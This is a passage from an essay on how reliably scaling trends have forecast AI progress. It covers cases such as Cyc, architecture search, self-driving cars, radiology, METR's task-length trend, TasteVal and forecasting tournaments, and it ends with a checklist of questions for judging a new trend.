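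These downward trends were often temporary. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 tasks on larger models and found that performance eventually turned upwards on six. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on all 11 either turned upwards or levelled off. Improvements can also reverse. On a task where the model should ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance rose at first and then fell as models grew. Larger models may therefore not follow even the direction of a trend seen in small ones.

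The contest can't show how common this is, because entrants chose tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy also falls as models reason for longer, much as MoGo played its capturing race worse with more search.

### Which quantities extrapolate well

Loss on a fixed sample of text is the safest quantity to extrapolate if the training method stays the same. GPT-4's loss matched a forecast from much smaller runs. But loss is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of conversational questions. One collection seemed to give better answers for a given loss when they measured loss on web text, but the other did when they measured it on computer code.

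Scores averaged over dozens of tasks, such as GPT-3's, are less regular than loss but much steadier than most single-task scores, because the irregularities partly cancel out. For a single task, the probability the model assigns to the right answer usually gives a better forecast than accuracy does. Accuracy is easiest to extrapolate once it has clearly risen above chance but is still well below its maximum.

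Forecasts are least reliable when they predict an error floor far below every measurement, the point where a flat curve will start to rise, or which of two methods will perform better at a much larger scale. Developers often most want to know these things before paying for a large training run. Even a good forecast of loss may not settle how large the model should be, as Chinchilla showed.

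## Signals that failed and real signals that were dismissed

People remember most of the measurements described so far because they came before a success. To judge how reliable such signals are, readers also need cases where a promising trend led to little and cases where experts dismissed evidence that turned out to matter.

### Cyc and its hand-written assertions

Cyc was an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing it down. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that AI programs failed in unfamiliar situations because they lacked general knowledge of the world, and planned to spend a decade supplying it. Staff encoded assertions, such as "you have to be awake to eat", in a logical language, and a program drew conclusions from them.

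Lenat believed people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knew enough would start to learn quickly by itself. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title's question was September 1, 1994.

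As evidence, he reported that each new fact took less work to enter than the last, because the concepts it relied on were already there. He gave no figures, but later totals allow a rough check. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports about a million hand-written assertions after 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 per person-year, at a cost of $200 million. These totals suggest that entry became perhaps 50% faster over 30 more years of growth, though staff also did other work and the two counts may not cover the same things. Lenat thought the exact number of assertions meant little, because one general rule about professions could replace a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

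The bigger problem is that nobody measured whether Cyc was getting better at learning. Lenat had predicted in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a program would change qualitatively once it knew enough. That forecast is hard to refute, because poor results could just mean that the program is still below the threshold. Some language models also scored at chance on exam questions until they crossed a threshold, but their loss fell steadily before then. Cyc had no equivalent of the loss, and its developers published no results on public benchmarks.

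The takeoff never came, though in 1995 Lenat still had high hopes for the next ten years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes commercial projects, including one that searched for patients suited to clinical studies. Few researchers elsewhere took up the approach, possibly because the system was closed, according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025).

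Language models learned much of the common sense Lenat wanted by training on text. He had argued that word statistics could not settle who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got about 88% of a standard set of such puzzles right. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) responded to the success of language models by noting that their answers are plausible but not necessarily correct, and proposed combining the models with a system like Cyc, whose reasoning people can check step by step.

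### Searching for network designs

In neural architecture search, a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. The input is the compute spent on the search. Researchers hoped that programs would replace human designers and keep improving on their work.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network to generate designs for other networks. They trained each design on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and used its accuracy as the reward for the generating network. The search ran on 800 GPUs and tried 12,800 designs. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, close to the 3.46% of a leading human-designed network. The next year their group searched for a small building block on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of it into a network for ImageNet. That network reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points better than the best published human design, and needed less computation.

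The ImageNet result was a real gain, but it did not depend much on the size of the search. By 2018 other researchers were finding designs of similar quality with a few days on a single graphics processor, compared with about 2,000 processor-days for the ImageNet search. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random from the same set of options did about as well as leading search methods. Much of the quality therefore came from the set of options, which people had chosen.

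Gwern, who had once been very interested in neural architecture search, called it "just a waste of compute compared to just scaling up a standard model" in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. This is a little harsh, since EfficientNet, a family of image networks that set an ImageNet record in 2019 with far fewer parameters than its rivals, grew out of a small network found by search. But people designed the Transformer, the most important new architecture of the period. Kaplan and colleagues then found that a Transformer's shape hardly affects its loss, so a search over shapes could do little to improve it.

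### Miles between interventions

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the car or its safety driver ends automatic driving. These interventions became the standard public measure of progress. The table gives approximate figures for Google's project, which became the company Waymo in December 2016.

| Reporting year | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
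| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

The distance quadrupled between the first two reports. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, and if the fourfold growth had continued, the cars would have passed that distance by 2020. Companies announced similar dates, though they rarely explained how they chose them. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that he wanted to make sure his son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides by then.

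Waymo's miles per intervention grew much more slowly after 2016, and in 2021 the figure fell by almost three-quarters as Waymo did more of its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder. The measure depends on the roads a company chooses and on what it counts as an intervention, and most interventions would not have ended in a crash. Waymo's competitor Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per intervention for 2022, far better than Waymo. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended its permits. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

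Developers fix the most common causes of interventions first, which leaves a long tail of rare situations, like the rare items that slow the learner in Hutter's model.

But Waymo did open a service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on the same roads. Even so, most people still drive themselves, and cars that can go anywhere unsupervised are not yet something people ordinarily buy. The forecasts could fairly have been called a failure in 2020. In 2026 they look right about the direction, but they were several years too early and greatly overestimated how quickly the service would spread.

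### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Neural networks had become much better at recognising photographs as labelled data and computing power grew, and medical scans are also images.

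He was partly right about AI's ability. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI support reduced the number of mammogram readings by radiologists by 44%, with at least as many cancers detected. But he was wrong about employment. In 2025, American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies.

Radiologists also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other doctors, and one study found that they spent only about a third of their time reading images. Programs often do worse on scans from hospitals that were not in their training data. Demand for scans also kept rising. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His longer limit of ten years ran out in November 2026. He could not have predicted how many radiologists hospitals would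 want to hire from even an accurate error curve for images.

### The vision paper that LeCun withdrew

In early 2012, Yann LeCun withdrew a paper from the main computer-vision conference after hostile reviews and wrote an angry letter to the organisers, which circulated online. He complained that the reviewers had counted it as a weakness that the system learned all its features instead of using hand-designed ones. The AlexNet team was referring to this dispute when it recalled a paper being rejected for using neural networks.

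The paper was almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012), by Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, including LeCun. Its system labeled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. A convolutional network processed the photograph at several resolutions, using the same filters at each, so it could use context from the whole scene without more parameters. The system then divided the photograph into regions that each seemed to contain a single kind of object. It set accuracy records on three datasets, with 8, 33 and 170 categories, and took less than a second per image, about a tenth of the time competing methods needed.

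The reviewers missed a good result, but the paper did not show a scaling trend. Its records came from one system, and it had no curve showing how a larger network or more images would change the results, so the work is a precursor of the networks that later dominated the field. The rejection also did little lasting harm. A machine-learning conference accepted a version of the paper a few months later, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn, and by 2015 convolutional networks were widespread at the conference that had rejected LeCun's paper.

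### Networks without convolution

A later experiment produced a discouraging result about scale. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tested whether simpler networks could match deep convolutional ones on CIFAR-10. They combined 16 deep convolutional networks into a "teacher" with 93.8% accuracy, then trained simpler "student" networks to reproduce its score for each category, which usually works better than training on the labels alone. They used an automatic search to tune the settings for each kind of student, so that poor tuning would not explain a poor result.

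| Student network | 1 million parameters | 31.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

Urban and colleagues concluded that the networks needed several layers of convolution. They thought a shallow network without convolution was very unlikely to catch up if it had 100 million parameters or fewer, and they found that adding more layers without convolution didn't significantly close the gap. Some readers took this as evidence that size and depth do little for a network unless people build the right structure into it.

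The table only partly supports that reading. The two-layer network without convolution made 24% fewer errors at the larger size, compared with 15% fewer for the network with four convolutional layers. But the two-layer network's gains shrank quickly, from 4.7 points for the first threefold increase in parameters to 0.9 for the last.

The experimenters had also held the data fixed, training every student on altered copies of the same 40,000 images. In 2023 Gregor Bachmann and colleagues trained deeper networks without convolution on about 12 million images before adapting them to CIFAR-10, and reached 95% accuracy, higher than the 2016 teacher. Their networks also had connections that skip layers, so data was not the only difference. The 2016 result was sound for its amount of data, but it was a weak forecast of what larger networks could do without convolution because it held data fixed,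 just as a speech-recognition curve measured on one small network holds network size fixed.

### Gwern's forecasts of 2022

Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, is a useful test because Branwen took scaling very seriously, made many forecasts for the next two years, and later added notes on how some of them turned out. Ten of the notes concern a particular forecast or expectation.

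| Forecast or expectation | Verdict in the later notes |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning and training on a model's own outputs will bring further gains | Right |
| Someone will build music generators | Right |
| Deep learning will take over data held in tables | Largely right |
| The usual way of routing inputs to sub-models is probably the wrong one | Right |
| At least one development will surprise everyone | Right (ChatGPT) |
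| Large companies will not give the public direct access to their models | Wrong |
| Large vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not yet proven |
| Models will keep learning without special methods | Supported by research, not used in practice |
| Simpler layers may replace attention, the Transformer's way of drawing on earlier tokens | Still plausible, but inferior so far |
| A larger version of Gato may generalise remarkably | Unknown |

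Five forecasts were right, one was wrong and four are undecided. This score somewhat overstates how good the forecasts were, because Gwern judged them and gave no probabilities. The forecast about music had no deadline, and two years of AI research were very likely to bring a surprise.

Several forecasts have not been clearly shown to be right or wrong. Gwern rightly expected video generation to advance quickly, but also expected "no major progress in self-driving cars", because cars could not run the largest models and the safety requirements were so strict. By May 2024 Cruise had lost its permits, but Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, so the self-driving forecast was at best half right.

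The clear miss was about how companies would behave. Gwern expected fear of bad publicity to keep large companies' models away from the public, but ChatGPT's popularity made those companies rush to release their own. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* similarly found that, in another set of forecasts, specific technical claims seemed to do better than claims about society, and that the forecasts tended to underestimate what AI could do.

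Some of the undecided forecasts went untested because developers stopped increasing the input. According to Gwern's notes, Google ended work on Gato when it moved DeepMind on to a ChatGPT competitor, and researchers largely gave up work on robustness.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What people measured | What they or their readers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Effort needed to enter a fact | A program that learns from text |
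| Architecture search | Accuracy of the best design found | Continuing gains from larger searches |
| Self-driving cars | Miles between interventions | Driverless cars in general use |
| Radiology | Errors on images | Fewer radiologists |
| LeCun's paper | Accuracy on three image collections | Learned features replacing hand-designed ones |
| Networks without convolution | Accuracy at several sizes, with the same images | Little benefit from size without convolution |

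For Cyc, self-driving cars and radiology, people measured something far removed from what they wanted to predict. Architecture search had a suitable measure, but its supporters mostly compared their designs with others of similar size, rather than with a bigger network trained using the same compute. LeCun's reviewers saw accuracy on the task itself but objected to the method. Urban and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, but the limit they found was partly due to their small data set.

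The size of the gap between what was measured and what was forecast is not a reliable test, though. Handwritten digits are very different from photographs, and the loss formulas of 2020 did not predict whether a model would be useful, yet AlexNet and GPT-3 both succeeded. It is also much easier to see which gap mattered once the outcome is known.

Six cases and one person's forecasts are too few to estimate how often scaling signals fail. Even if the six were a random sample and three had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The sample isn't random, because the cases come from arguments that people still remember, and failed trends in obscure subfields are usually forgotten. The division into failed signals and dismissed ones is also debatable. Layer-wise pretraining and n-gram counting could be added to the failures, GPT-3 was both dismissed and successful,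 and self-driving cars have moved from one group to the other since 2020.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by fixing the questions in advance. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the accuracy of the first survey "mind-boggling" but rates the second much less favorably. Even systematic surveys can therefore give opposite impressions depending on the year.

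## How to judge a scaling signal when it appears

Anyone reading about the 2010 digit networks today knows that AlexNet followed two years later, which makes the old evidence look stronger than it was. Knowing the outcome also affects which evidence people look for, since few would revisit the digit networks' error rates if AlexNet had failed.

### Hindsight and selection

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement, an effect known as hindsight bias. In his paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while each of the four other groups also read a sentence that gave a different outcome as the true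 one.

| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group had only 20 students, but the pattern held in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons across four events, with an average rise of 10.8 points. The facts students considered relevant also depended on which outcome they believed. Those who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers learned caution after defeats as highly relevant, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not. In a second experiment, students who were told to answer as if they did not know the outcome overestimated what they would have known.

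FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Selection bias would remain even if nobody's judgement were distorted. Imagine 1,000 published scaling trends, of which 50 lead to a large advance, so that a trend picked at random has a 5% chance. Suppose 80% of those 50 trends are smooth over a wide range, but only 10% of the other 950 are. Smoothness is then eight times as likely in a trend that succeeds. There are 40 smooth successes and 95 smooth failures, so a reader who comes across a smooth trend should give it a chance of 40/135, or about 30%. The same calculation in odds is

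1/19 × 8 = 8/19, which is a probability of 8/27 ≈ 30%

A historian who starts from the 50 advances, by contrast, finds that smooth trends preceded 40 of them, which makes smoothness look like an excellent sign. If people have also forgotten nine-tenths of the failures, smooth trends seem to succeed about 80% of the time.

A 30% chance may well justify a small experiment, but the trend will still probably lead to nothing. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to 77%, but two curves from the same network and the same images are not independent.

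### Six questions

No formula gives the strength of a real trend, but six questions cover most of what has gone wrong with extrapolations in the past.

1. How many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) does the trend cover? Over a single factor of ten, very different curves fit equally well. A trend that has stayed straight over six has had many more chances to bend.
2. Can the input still grow cheaply? Somebody has to pay for the increase, and the exponent determines how much. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible error takes about a million times the input.
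3. Does the trend hold across tasks and methods? A curve from one system may reflect how its developers tuned it. Similar slopes from several designs suggest that the slope comes from the task or the data.
4. Does the measure track what matters? Miles between interventions rose for years without telling anyone when driverless cars would be in general use.
5. Has a prediction outside the measured range come true? Anyone can make a curve fit existing points by adding constants to the formula. A forecast made before the measurement can fail.
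6. Is a ceiling known? A reader who knows the error floor can work out how much improvement is left, unless the floor comes from something the experimenters held fixed.

A bad answer to the second or fourth question can make a trend useless for forecasting, even if the trend is smooth. Bad answers to the first and fifth are less serious, because they often just mean that nobody has run the next experiment. The answers also overlap, so multiplying six separate ratios would give false confidence.

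### The questions at four dates

The table applies the questions to what the public could have known at each date.

| Question | 2001: more text | September 2012: bigger image networks | Early 2020: bigger language models | End of 2022: more computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude | Three | One to one and a half | Six for parameters, three for text | Three for samples, almost none for length of reasoning |
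| Cheap growth | Yes for raw text, no for most labels | Yes | Yes, for rich companies | Yes, but users pay on every question |
| Tasks and methods | Four algorithms, one kind of task | Digits, thumbnails and four small contests | Several kinds of text, with similar curves for images and speech | Code, mathematics and games |
| Measure | Weak (choosing between confused words) | Fair (small pictures) | Fair (loss) | Good where something can check the answer |
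| Prediction come true | None for text | None for photographs | Yes, on a smaller scale | None for language |
| Ceiling | Nearly half of the remaining errors, for that kind of program | Unknown for photographs | No floor found, but the formulas conflict not far beyond GPT-3's size | Selection soon levels off; unknown for long reasoning |

In 2001 a reader could be fairly sure that more text would improve programs that used word statistics, and results in machine translation confirmed this within six years. But the curves gave no sign that a program would be able to answer questions, so a forecast of modern language models would have needed some other basis.

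Someone with two graphics cards could have filled the gaps in the 2012 column in a few weeks by training a convolutional network at three sizes on part of ImageNet and plotting the missing curve. The experiment was worth running even without much confidence in the result.

The evidence was strongest in early 2020. A reader then had good reason to expect GPT-3's loss to be close to the forecast, but much less reason to expect the model to learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. By the end of 2022, the case for sampling many answers was strong for tasks where a program could check them. The case for very long reasoning rested mainly on results from games and had perhaps an even chance of being right.

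The questions come from the same history, so they unsurprisingly favour 2020. All four dates are also remembered for what followed. Trends whose outcome nobody knows yet make a fairer test.

### METR's task-length trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of recent progress. Its testers give AI agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rate each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which they expect it to succeed half the time. They run the model six times on each task and fit the curve

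chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) also gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is only a tenth, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about an hour.

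The time horizon has grown from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Those four orders of magnitude were not equally difficult to gain. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so nobody can establish that ability is growing exponentially.

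METR's chart is also not strictly a scaling trend, because its horizontal axis is release date rather than an input that developers can increase. Larger training runs, better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all contribute to the rise, and progress on any of them could slow.

The growth rate in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

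The trend has also produced checkable predictions. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best measured model was then at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 for that date. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came the following month. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March she thought her forecast was much too low, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

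Time horizons had become difficult to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit comes from the test and doesn't show where the models will stop improving. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but still finds that measurement is becoming more difficult.

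The trend's weakest point is how well its tasks represent ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people who set the human times also lack a regular employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new contractor could do in two hours. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

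In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had already described how the company's own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents succeeded on 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

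Naam's ratios are rough, because the METR-style horizons are estimated from a general index of ability and some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. But a thirtyfold gap is too large to ignore. The trend is good evidence that models will handle longer software tasks with clear goals, but we can infer little from it about how soon they will do a researcher's whole job.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

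Part of that job is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then chooses the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

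The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of an expert's cost. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

The recent trend covers a short range. Doubling every three months for ten months is a tenfold increase, about the same range as the digit networks of 2010 covered. There are also only eight tasks, and results often differed between them by a factor of more than ten. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, but the confidence interval for the doubling time still runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

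A second measure from the same runs, the quality of the final result compared with the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. Both trends can be true because progress slows over the course of a run. If the last half of an expert's computing time improves the result by only 10%, a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The faster trend is therefore the right one for estimating how much computing time a model would save, but it is a misleading guide to how much better the model's results will be.

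TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose problems worth solving. The researchers supply the problem and, in most runs, a quick and accurate score. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by having models pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

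Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models, and none contained a component new to the literature. They all adjusted, combined or modified known methods. The same was true of the human submissions, so this doesn't prove that the models are less inventive than people, but progress could slow if further gains require new ideas.

One experiment varied an input directly. Across four settings, Claude Opus 5.0 chose better experiments the more it wrote between them. The last step raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval for that step includes no gain.

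Nobody has yet tested a forecast from the trend. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing model of AI progress, which moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call this a naive extrapolation. Judged by the six questions, the trend is a good reason to repeat the measurement in six months but weak evidence for a particular date.

### How forecasters have done

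In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI tests over the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the later figure was surprisingly high. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, nearly the score forecast for three years later.

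The error came partly from a scaling trend. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they extended the curve for model size and calculated that 40% accuracy would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Google's Minerva had 540 billion. Google had trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, let it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common of many answers. Without that vote, it scored 33.6%. The calculation failed as a forecast for the same reason as Cobbe and colleagues' calculation for school mathematics.

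Steinhardt's forecasters also underestimated progress on the MMLU exam questions (57% forecast, 67.5% actual), but they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures designed to fool them (70% forecast, 67% actual).

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, who had unusually good records on earlier questions. Four of the AI questions had answers by mid-2025. Three were about test scores, and the fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

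These are only a few questions, and all concern tests with clear answers, the area where AI has advanced fastest. They don't show that forecasts about jobs or whole industries are also too cautious. Predictions about radiologists and driverless cars were too bold.

Some current forecasts rest heavily on recent measurements of AI progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

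They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new date depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

### Would anyone see the next advance coming?

The six questions only work if there is a curve to examine, and there may be none if the next advance comes from a method that nobody has measured. Some people infer that human-level AI must be far off because it will need a new method that nobody has yet.

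The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

a / (a + t)

The Transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for something equally important is another nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it takes less. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it arrives within about five years. Someone who thinks AI needs a new method should therefore take seriously the chance that it arrives around 2030.

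Alexander also thinks new methods have mattered in the past because they let developers keep scaling after an old method stopped improving with scale. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to take a risk on alternatives. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried out ideas they already had, then growth from the same point at the same rate, since the computing power would already be in place. On this view, extrapolating current trends is the best forecast even if the method changes.

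The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next Transformer, so it supports long delays as well as short ones. The result depends on which events count as landmarks, and Alexander's list contains only steps that led to today's models. Layer-wise pretraining, which looked like a landmark in 2010, is missing. The few months of confusion he allows for may also be too short. Bengio's 2003 neural language model took about a decade to catch on, though Alexander could fairly reply that AI was then a small field with little money. The arrival of o1 just as larger pretraining runs began to disappoint fits his account well.

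Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, expects much less warning. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple general learning method that AI researchers have not found yet. People used it to invent science and technology without anyone to copy. Language models, he argues, became useful early because they imitate skills that people had already written down. A system that learned without imitation would seem irrelevant until it could work things out for itself, and by then it would need so little further development to surpass people that nobody would have time to observe a scaling trend. He estimates that the remaining work would take perhaps 30 person-years or less, and thinks training would need far less computing power than companies now own.

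A promising method can look hopeless when researchers test it on a small scale, as neural translation did, because it may overtake an older method only at a larger scale. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, started with random play but after 36 hours of training could beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

But those 36 hours came after a decade of steadily stronger Go programs and after researchers had worked out how to combine networks with search. The old idea behind AlexNet also needed years of work on neurons, data and graphics processors before it succeeded. Byrnes has to assume that the new method will need much less of this work than earlier ones did. The brain's method may also be more complex than he thinks, since evolution had a very long time to add useful details. Imitation also explains less of what language models do than it did when he wrote, now that they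 learn from trial and error and prove theorems that no person had proved.

The dispute is partly about how much warning a scaling trend would give. Thompson measured the effect of deeper search in chess 15 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The digit networks came two years before AlexNet, and OpenAI's formulas came four months before GPT-3. Outsiders may also not see a trend that exists. OpenAI's charts for o1 had no numbers on the compute axes, and a company that finds the next trend will have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.
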